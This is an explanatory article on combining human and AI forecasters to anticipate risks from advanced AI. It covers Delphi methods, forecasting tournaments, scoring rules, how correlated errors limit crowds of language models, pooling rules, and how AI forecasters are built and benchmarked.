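# Human-machine collective intelligence for anticipating and reducing risks from advanced AI

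## What is human-machine collective intelligence, and why is it applied to AI risk?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to judge, solve problems or decide better than its members would alone. Human-machine collective intelligence is the same ability in a mixed group, where both people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems contribute judgements or work. The AI members are mostly language models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are trained on text and answer in text. Researchers have begun to use mixed groups to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause serious harm, to watch for warning signs and to choose measures against it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes harms that include biological or cyber weapons that malicious people could not design without AI, autonomous systems that act unpredictably outside human oversight, and the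 destabilising of economies and politics.

Collective intelligence does not require computers, or even people. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) count as examples juries, elections, prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast, and schools of fish, which can follow a temperature gradient that no single fish can sense. In each case, the group combines information scattered among its members. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish two ways of doing this. The "wisdom of crowds" comes from averaging independent judgements from people who have little contact with one another. Collective intelligence in their narrower sense comes from members who interact and adjust to one another. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about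 the boundary between the two. Work on AI risk draws on both.

It is harder for a group to outperform all its members when one of them is a machine. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) notes that combinations of people and AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, and therefore asks anyone who claims a benefit to compare the combination with strong alternatives. If a team does better than its human members but worse than its language model, it would have been better to use the model's answer alone.

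### Three ways of combining people and machines

In the simplest arrangement, called pooling, people and machines each give an estimate, and a rule such as taking the mean or median combines the estimates into one. The general term for this is aggregation. Pooling gains little from a machine that repeats what the people already think, or from people who have all consulted the same machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites evidence that language models make people's wording more alike and reduce the variation between their contributions, so adding AI to a group does not necessarily make it more diverse.

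In assistance, the machine supplies advice, evidence or criticism, and a person makes the judgement. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites work by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues in which language-model assistants raised the accuracy of human forecasters by 23% without making their forecasts more alike. *The Market Is the Reward*, however, raises the possibility that a tool could improve each person's forecast without adding to the population's total information, if everybody receives the same advice. A fair test of assistance therefore needs several comparisons. For example, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compares 12 three-person teams that forecast without AI, 14 teams that had access to one of four language models, and the four models answering all 30 questions by themselves.

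People and machines can also divide a task between them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, in this way. The lead researcher wrote structured outlines, language models drafted most of the prose, and the human team checked and revised it over dozens of exchanges. The checking was necessary because the drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and sometimes overstated how confident a source had been. The team thought this arrangement let a few people cover a large literature faster and more rigorously, but they did not compare the result with a report written the ordinary way.

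Cui and Yasseri describe AI's role as ranging from assistive tool to participating member, and the three arrangements fall at different points in that range. Many real systems use more than one arrangement.

### From Delphi to AI forecasters

The oldest of the main roots is the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a controlled summary of the group's answers between rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the repeated feedback at RAND in 1953. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early exercise in which seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check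 the estimates, and narrowing the range did not necessarily make them more accurate. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave the aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group, which concerns agreement as much as truth.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested group estimates using questions whose answers the experimenters knew. He reasoned that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation, so the result depends on the procedure for drawing on both. In ten experiments at RAND, 14 groups of students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. Dalkey attributed the poorer results of discussion to dominant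 talkers, irrelevant conversation and pressure to conform.

Students answering almanac questions differ from experts judging the future, and RAND itself soon published a critique of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Researchers still use it, including on AI risk. As early as 1968, Brown expected in *Delphi Process* that within a few years each expert would have a console linked to a computer, which would calculate the group's response and send it back.

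Forecasting tournaments added the checking that Delphi lacked. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) defines them as competitions on equal terms that show which "individuals, teams, or algorithms" give more accurate probabilities on which topics. Contestants give a probability for a precisely worded event with a deadline, such as a named prime minister leaving office before 1 January. The organisers score the forecast after the deadline.

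One quality of a good forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gave every question the long-run average would be calibrated but nearly useless. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

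Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16 if they state 0.8, and 0.20 if they state 1.0.

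From 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a large forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winning team randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. About 45 minutes of training in probability improved accuracy over the whole year. Forecasters who worked in online teams did better than those who worked alone. This seems at odds with Dalkey's result, but these teams had months to gather news, and the organisers had taught them to criticise one another's reasoning.

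After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters, a name now used for people whose forecasts rank among the most accurate in scored tournaments. In the second year, their Brier scores averaged 0.25 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.07 for those made in its last, compared with 0.46 and 0.26 for untrained people working alone. (Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for both outcomes, so their figures for yes-or-no questions are double those from the formula above.) The superforecasters' advantage did not fade in the second year, as it would have if it had been due to luck. A later paper from the project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, concludes that such people are "partly discovered and partly created".

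IARPA then sponsored a Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human forecasters with machines. Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines*, draw on two systems from the competition, SAGE and MATRICS, to describe a general method they call aggregative crowdsourced forecasting. Members of a varied crowd independently give probabilities and written reasons. Machine-learning models look for signs that a forecast may be biased, reweight the forecasts accordingly and combine them into a single estimate for decision-makers. SAGE and MATRICS also give people model-based guidance before they commit to a forecast, so the systems both assist individual forecasters and pool their forecasts.

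The case for combining people and machines is that they have different skills. Statistical models find patterns in structured data quickly and may avoid some human biases. People do not need structured data and can notice factors missing from a model's data, so Gurney and colleagues suggest that a system should detect exceptional cases and pass them to its human members. They report that SAGE can improve aggregate forecasts, but that forecasters needed some expertise to use its output. People may also distrust a good model or defer to a bad one. Shared information can also make a crowd less accurate even as it makes individuals more accurate. In a study of corporate earnings estimates, this happened because participants who saw public information gave too little weight to what they knew privately.

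Language models changed the machine's role because they can read a question in plain language and answer it without a purpose-built statistical model. An AI forecaster now means a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. *From Prediction to Foresight* concluded from work done between 2022 and 2024 that such systems were approaching human forecasters but had not yet surpassed them. The models in that work are now several generations old.

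### Why AI risk suits the approach, and why it resists it

Yang and Sandberg make the general argument for treating catastrophe as a problem of collective intelligence. They argue that the outcome of nearly every danger depends partly on how well groups perform: whether scientists notice the threat, whether governments believe them, and whether millions of people change what they do. Most work on global catastrophic risks instead takes one danger at a time and looks for a technical remedy. Yang and Sandberg compare this to protecting a tightrope walker by trying to prevent each gust of wind that might cause a fall. They compare improving collective intelligence to giving the walker a balancing pole, which helps against every gust.

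Yang and Sandberg also object to treating these matters purely as problems of coordination between parties with conflicting interests, an approach that focuses on avoiding bad outcomes such as the overuse of a shared resource. They ask instead how a group can process scattered information effectively, and they treat differences between members as useful. They acknowledge that their evidence for extending findings about ordinary groups to catastrophes is thin, since most studies of collective intelligence concern routine tasks such as brainstorming or medical diagnosis. They leave to future research whether the findings hold in urgent, high-stakes situations, along with questions about human-AI groups.

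AI risk fits their description well because the relevant knowledge is scattered among people who seldom work together. Sarma and colleagues want econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join a field that now relies on a narrow set of methods, while Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing writers of disaster scenarios with insurance underwriters. The field also has few specialists. Yang and Sandberg describe the AI safety community as a "committed minority", like the small groups of scientists who first traced lead pollution and the loss of ozone.

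The subject also changes quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading companies each released a major new model between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates before its next yearly edition. They conclude that annual assessments may be too slow. *The Market Is the Reward* expects AI agents to monitor continuously and make analyses easy to repeat, both of which would clearly be useful to a small field. Some proposals are far more ambitious. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), for example, proposes a "planetary-scale" system to collect predictions from people and AI.

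The method also works less well for this subject because forecasters do not agree on what they are forecasting. A common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but other definitions give very different dates. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Averaging forecasts of different events does not give an estimate of any one of them. Clearer wording would help only partly, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

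Some of the best evidence is also private. How much AI already speeds up AI research is directly relevant to how suddenly capabilities might grow. But the most informative records of this speedup, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the AI companies, so a group can pool this evidence only if its members know it or can obtain it.

The hardest problem is the lack of past cases. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine. When regulators worry that a new drug may damage the liver, they know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and they can estimate how often it occurs from trials and patient records. Climate science likewise has measured quantities and physical models. Many possible harms from advanced AI have never happened, and no one has thought of them yet, so analysts cannot list all the events whose probabilities they would estimate.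 Gurney and colleagues' method is weakest here because its models need plentiful, well-structured data that resemble future cases.

Forecasts about AGI are hard to score because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check calibration. The problem is worse for forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by some date and another gives 5%. If the date passes without one, their Brier scores on that question are 0.0001 and 0.0025. The difference is tiny, and the 1% forecast scores better even if 5% was the better judgement.

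## When does a group judge better than its members?

For the simplest kind of pooling, the mean, an exact identity connects the group's error with its members' errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 in work on neural networks. Call the outcome *y* (1 or 0, as in the Brier score), a member's forecast *p* and the mean of all the forecasts *m*. Each member's error then splits into two parts: *p* − *y* = (*p* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*). Squaring gives (*p* − *m*)² + 2(*p* − *m*)(*m* − *y*) + (*m* − *y*)². Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because their differences from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives:

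group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread

The spread here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Suppose two people give an event chances of 0.6 and 0.3, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.325. Each forecast is 0.15 from the mean of 0.45, so the spread is 0.15² = 0.0225. The group's squared error is therefore 0.325 − 0.0225 = 0.3025, which equals (0.45 − 1)².

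The spread is never negative, so the mean always does at least as well as the average member. It may still do worse than the best member, as it does here. On a single yes-or-no question, the mean cannot beat the best member, because all the forecasts lie on the same side of the outcome. Over several questions it can, if different members do best on different ones. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gave 0.5 and 0.9. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.13, but their mean forecast, 0.7 for both events, scores 0.09.

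The identity also does not show that more disagreement makes a group more accurate. If the second person in the first example had said 0 instead of 0.3, the spread would have quadrupled to 0.09, but the average error would have risen to 0.58 and the group's error to 0.49. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against this misreading and cites forecasting data in which wider spreads were associated with larger group errors. The extent to which members make the same mistakes is a better guide to how much a group can gain from combining their judgments.

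### Why shared errors limit a crowd

Suppose *n* forecasters' errors average zero and have the same variance, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each *r* times as large as a variance. Dividing by *n*² shows that the error variance of the mean forecast is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single forecaster.

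| Correlation of errors | 2 forecasters | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 87% | 82% | 80% |

If forecasters' errors are independent, the average of ten forecasts has a tenth of the error variance of a single forecast. With a correlation of 0.8 between errors, the average still has 82% of that variance, and adding a thousand more forecasters would barely reduce it. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share.

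Combining different ways of thinking can make a group more accurate. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports an experiment in which some people judged the likely results of 48 matches by intuition and others by analysis. The experiment measured error against the probabilities implied by betting odds. Groups of ten analytical judges were off by 16.2 points on average, groups of ten intuitive judges by 14.7, and mixed groups of ten by 11.1. Even a mixed pair, at 13.9, came closer to the odds than ten people who all used the same approach.

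Crowds of language models seem to have much less of this variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models are old and had no search tools. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, averaging three such models would remove only about 15% of the error. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

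Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. But the 0.77 overstates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is partly chance. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with several wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would fall for them too. More worryingly, more accurate models had more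 similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company. Using models from several companies may therefore add less variety as the models improve.

Shared errors can make a group less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested knowledge rather than forecasting, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) also found that an ensemble of 20 models did worse than the best one in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the group, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are in, and pooling at least protects against picking a bad one.

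People who rely on the same few models could also come to share the models' errors, a condition Spiro calls "epistemic monoculture". Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but Spiro could explain this as movement towards the right answer. The test is weak evidence that monoculture is absent today, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated and it covered the first months of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used such tools.

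### When a less accurate forecaster still helps

A person who forecasts less accurately than a machine can still improve its estimate, provided their errors differ enough. Suppose both have unbiased errors, with a typical size (standard deviation) of *s* for the machine and *t* for the person, and a correlation of *r*. If the combined estimate gives the person a weight of *w* and the machine 1 − *w*, its error variance is:

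(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*t*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rst*

When *w* is 0, the combined error variance equals the machine's own, *s*². As the person's weight *w* rises from 0, the variance initially changes at a rate of 2*s*(*rt* − *s*). It therefore falls if the correlation *r* is less than *s*/*t*, the machine's error size divided by the person's. The variance is smallest when *w* is (*s*² − *rst*)/(*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*).

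For example, suppose the machine's error size is 1, the person's is 1.2 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Including the person helps, because 0.5 is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The best weight for the person is 0.4/1.24, or about 0.32, which reduces the error variance by about 13% compared with using the machine alone. A plain average reduces it by 9%, so most of the benefit here does not depend on getting the weights right. The weights would matter much more if the person's error size were 2, because the person's best weight would then be zero and a plain average would raise the error variance by 75%.

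If the correlation is above the threshold, the best weight for the person's forecast is negative. The combined estimate then subtracts part of that forecast to correct for mistakes the two share.

All this assumes that errors are unbiased and that their correlation is known. Forecasters can estimate bias and correlation from past questions, but a small sample gives unreliable weights. Experiments that combine people with machines also do not always find the gain that the formula allows. There are no past questions about AI catastrophe, so any weights have to come from other subjects, where people and machines may make different errors than they would on this one.

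### Tests on crowds of AI forecasters

In an encouraging early study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But the comparison used only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference. It also did not establish which models were worth including.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic studied that question in June 2026. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, such as whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum before July 2025. The five AI forecasters were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model that Mantic had trained further for forecasting. Each looked for evidence and then gave a probability. The researchers scored all 101 ways of dividing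 five forecasts per question among the models, with no more than three from any one model.

The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To see how much each member mattered, Aitchison and colleagues compared this team with the best team without that member. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower. The best team without the specially trained model scored about 0.6 lower, and leaving out either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1. Grok ranked only third when forecasting alone, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Gemini and GPT-5 were so alike that one could replace the other.

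These differences are small, and the researchers used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it. They consider the ranking robust and the sizes of the differences approximate. Without confidence intervals, even the ranking could partly reflect luck.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) tested in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects forecasts before anyone knows the answers. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and paired the rest, giving 1,121 pairs in total. They fitted weights for each pair on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

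In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best model, but only 28% of all the pairs did so, and only 6% did with a plain average. Peng and colleagues identified the winning pairs from their test scores, whereas a forecaster would have to choose a pair in advance. Because the largest group had 136 pairs, some probably did this well by chance.

The fitted weights also did not have to add up to 1. In one group, the winning pair had weights of 0.53 and 0.13, which lowered the combined forecasts by about a third. Lowering forecasts helps if models tend to overestimate how often things happen, and it would help a single model too. To check this, Peng and colleagues adjusted each weaker model's probabilities separately. The best adjusted model matched the group's top model in seven groups, but matched the best pair in only two. So combining models probably adds something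 beyond this adjustment. Adjusting the top model as well would have been a harder test.

Adding more models made little difference. Teams of three weaker models matched or beat the best model in 12 groups, and teams of four or five in 11. This roughly matches the variance formula for highly correlated forecasters, where the second member brings most of the available gain.

Douven tested whether a good set of weights favours independent models. He asked 15 models, without search tools, about events on the play-money prediction market Manifold. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after the models' training data ended. The weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for the plain mean. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Models with more independent errors tended to get weights further from zero (a rank correlation of 0.48), while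 accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the size of the weight (−0.08).

This fits the theory but only weakly supports it. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. More importantly, even the weighted crowd barely beat the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, so its forecasts contained very little information about these events. Douven also found a formula that uses just two of the models and scored 0.243. That formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, so much of its advantage over the plain mean may have come from avoiding extreme forecasts.

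AI forecasters can also read one another's reasoning before answering, much as experts do in a Delphi exercise. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 Metaculus questions with groups of three. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one of these models. Each member made a forecast, saw the whole group's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. In half the tests all three members had the same background information, and in the other half each had a different part of it. The researchers scored the median forecast by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

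| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Only the mixed groups improved, by about 4%, and only one of the two improvements was statistically significant. That one would not be significant after a standard correction for running four tests. Schneider and Schramm had expected the models to benefit from sharing what each knew, but the background information did not improve the forecasts even when a model had all of it. They suggest that copies of one model may have the same biases and so offer each other no outside view, but the experiment did not measure whether different models made different errors.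 Shared biases are also a concern with simulated experts, which are language models told to answer as specialists with given backgrounds, because their estimates can differ very little.

### How the pooling rule changes the answer

The median is an alternative to the mean for combining forecasts. It is the middle forecast, so it does not depend on how extreme the others are. Another popular rule uses the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The rule multiplies the *n* forecasters' odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer.

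The rules give similar answers for probabilities near 50%, but their answers can differ widely for small risks. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 0.1% and another at 10%. The mean is about 5%. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 95, or roughly 1%, so the choice of rule changes the estimate about fivefold. The gap can be wider with larger groups. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.1%, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.2%, and the median is 0.1%.

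The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. If only one of them has the correct model of the world, and nobody can tell which, the mean is exactly right, because a 50% chance of 0.1% plus a 50% chance of 10% is 5.05%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean in a similar case, where someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If instead each expert has seen part of the evidence, both forecasts are informative, and pooling the odds gives real weight to the 0.1% as a sign that the risk is low. The mean gives it little weight, and would still be about 5% if the first expert had said one in a billion. But pooling odds can be too sensitive to very low forecasts, since a single forecast of exactly zero makes the group's answer zero, whatever the others think.

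The choice of average has already affected an estimate of AI risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used the geometric mean of odds to get a headline figure of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. The ordinary mean of the same results is 9.7%. Bates defended the lower figure by arguing that ordinary means mislead when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention usually needs the expected harm, which depends on the ordinary mean if the range reflects doubt about which estimate is right.

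Tests on ordinary questions do not settle whether it is better to average probabilities or pool odds. Advocates of pooling odds report that it scores better on human forecasts. In Douven's test of 15 language models, the mean did best, with a Brier score of 0.313 against 0.343 for the median, and the geometric mean of odds did worse than both. All three scored worse than always answering 50%, so the mean may have done best only because it was the least extreme of three overconfident answers. In the study by Peng and colleagues, averaging probabilities and pooling odds did about equally well for pairs with equal weights. None of these studies tested the rules specifically on risks of 1% or less, where the choice matters most.

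Some forecasters also extremize the pooled figure, moving it further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Suppose three people start from 50%, each sees a different and independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. All the pooling rules above give 70%. But someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds, getting (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 3 gives the same answer. If the three had all read the same article, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the group overconfident. Language models trained on much the same text are probably closer to the people who read the same article.

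Extremizing is especially risky for rare events because it treats 50% as everyone's starting point. Suppose two forecasters both put a catastrophe at 1%. Squaring the odds lowers this to about 0.01%. But if both had started from a base rate of 0.1%, and each had found separate evidence that made the event about ten times as likely, their combined evidence would put it at about 9%. For AI catastrophe, there is no agreed base rate.

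## How well do AI systems forecast compared with skilled people?

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the most skilled people on questions about public events that resolve within a few months. Metaculus regularly runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals won easily in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they also finished ahead in summer 2026, but by a margin far too small to distinguish from luck.

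### How an AI forecaster works

In an AI forecaster, a program called a scaffold takes the language model through a series of steps. Metaculus runs dozens of bots with some of the simplest scaffolds. Each bot searches the news, puts a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, asks a model for a probability five times and submits a combination of the five answers. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes and how each outcome could come about, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

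More elaborate systems first split the question into smaller ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes a system from the company Cassi AI that writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

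In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are copies of a model that each work on part of a problem. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Its main reason was that halving the rate would require several unlikely things, including treatments that work against more than 200 viruses and people willing to use them regularly. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know before 2040 whether they were right.

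After combining its estimates, a program may recalibrate the result. A common method, Platt scaling, converts the probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies this by a number *a*, adds a number *b* and converts back to a probability. The developer picks the *a* and *b* that would have given past forecasts the best scores. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0, a forecast of 90% becomes 85%. If *a* is above 1 and *b* is 0, the method extremizes the forecast, moving it further from 50%.

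Many bots also cap their forecasts, for example at 2% and 98%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 98% lowers the score by about 2 points if the event happens and raises it by about 300 if it does not. A cap therefore protects a bot that has misread the question. But a capped bot cannot give a probability below its lower limit, so it is no use for estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe.

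### What each step is worth

In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question. One point is roughly a 1% difference in the probability given to the actual outcome. Plain bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so a good scaffold improved scores by about as much as nine months of model progress.

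It is harder to say which steps produce this gain. The evidence is best for searching and recalibrating, because researchers have compared forecasts with and without them. In a live test, AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without its search tools. The system also did better when the model could choose further searches than when it was limited to one. Recalibrating with Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both improvements were statistically significant.

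Most of the evidence on the other steps comes from surveys of bot makers. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after the autumn tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes, and ran another survey after the spring 2026 tournament. The table gives the correlation between each practice and a bot's score.

| Practice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Calculating base rates rigorously | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
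| Capping forecasts | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |

Capping and base rates looked valuable in autumn but had almost no relationship with scores in spring. About 86% of the autumn prize winners combined several forecasts, but in spring the bots that did so scored slightly lower than the rest (−0.19). Bots that researched sub-questions scored slightly higher (0.24). Metaculus tested 33 features on the spring data, from at most 42 bots. Four features passed the usual threshold for significance, compared with the one or two expected by chance, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests. These surveys are therefore too small to establish the value of any single step. Bot makers who follow one good practice probably follow others too, which also makes the effect of each step hard to isolate.

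### Why tests on past questions can mislead

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about events that have already happened. The test fails if the answer reaches the model, a problem known as leakage. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search may return an article updated after the event. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier scores between models that did not know the outcomes and models told to pretend they did not.

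Several early claims that AI had matched the best people relied on such tests. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But their system scored 0.0999 before recalibration, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. Another researcher, Halawi, could not reproduce the result on different questions. AIA Forecaster later scored 0.108 on past questions where the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of their search results. If a leaked answer lowered the squared error from 0.3 to 0 on just one question in a hundred, the average would fall by 0.003, the system's entire lead.

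Live tests avoid leakage because their questions have answers that nobody can look up yet. But results take months, and nobody can repeat a test under the same conditions because the web keeps changing.

### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test that issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future*, October 2025). Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia. One was whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One of these was whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030.

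Forecasters on the benchmark's main leaderboard see the market price for each market question, usually from about ten days before forecasts are due. The price is a strong starting point, and some models just repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. In October 2025 it was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer models.

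Forecasters answer different questions at different times, so their plain Brier scores are not comparable. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the forecaster scores 0.16 and the price scores 0.20, the adjusted score is −0.04, and a negative number means the forecaster beat the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates every question's difficulty and every forecaster's accuracy together. The benchmark then averages the scores for the two question types with equal weight.

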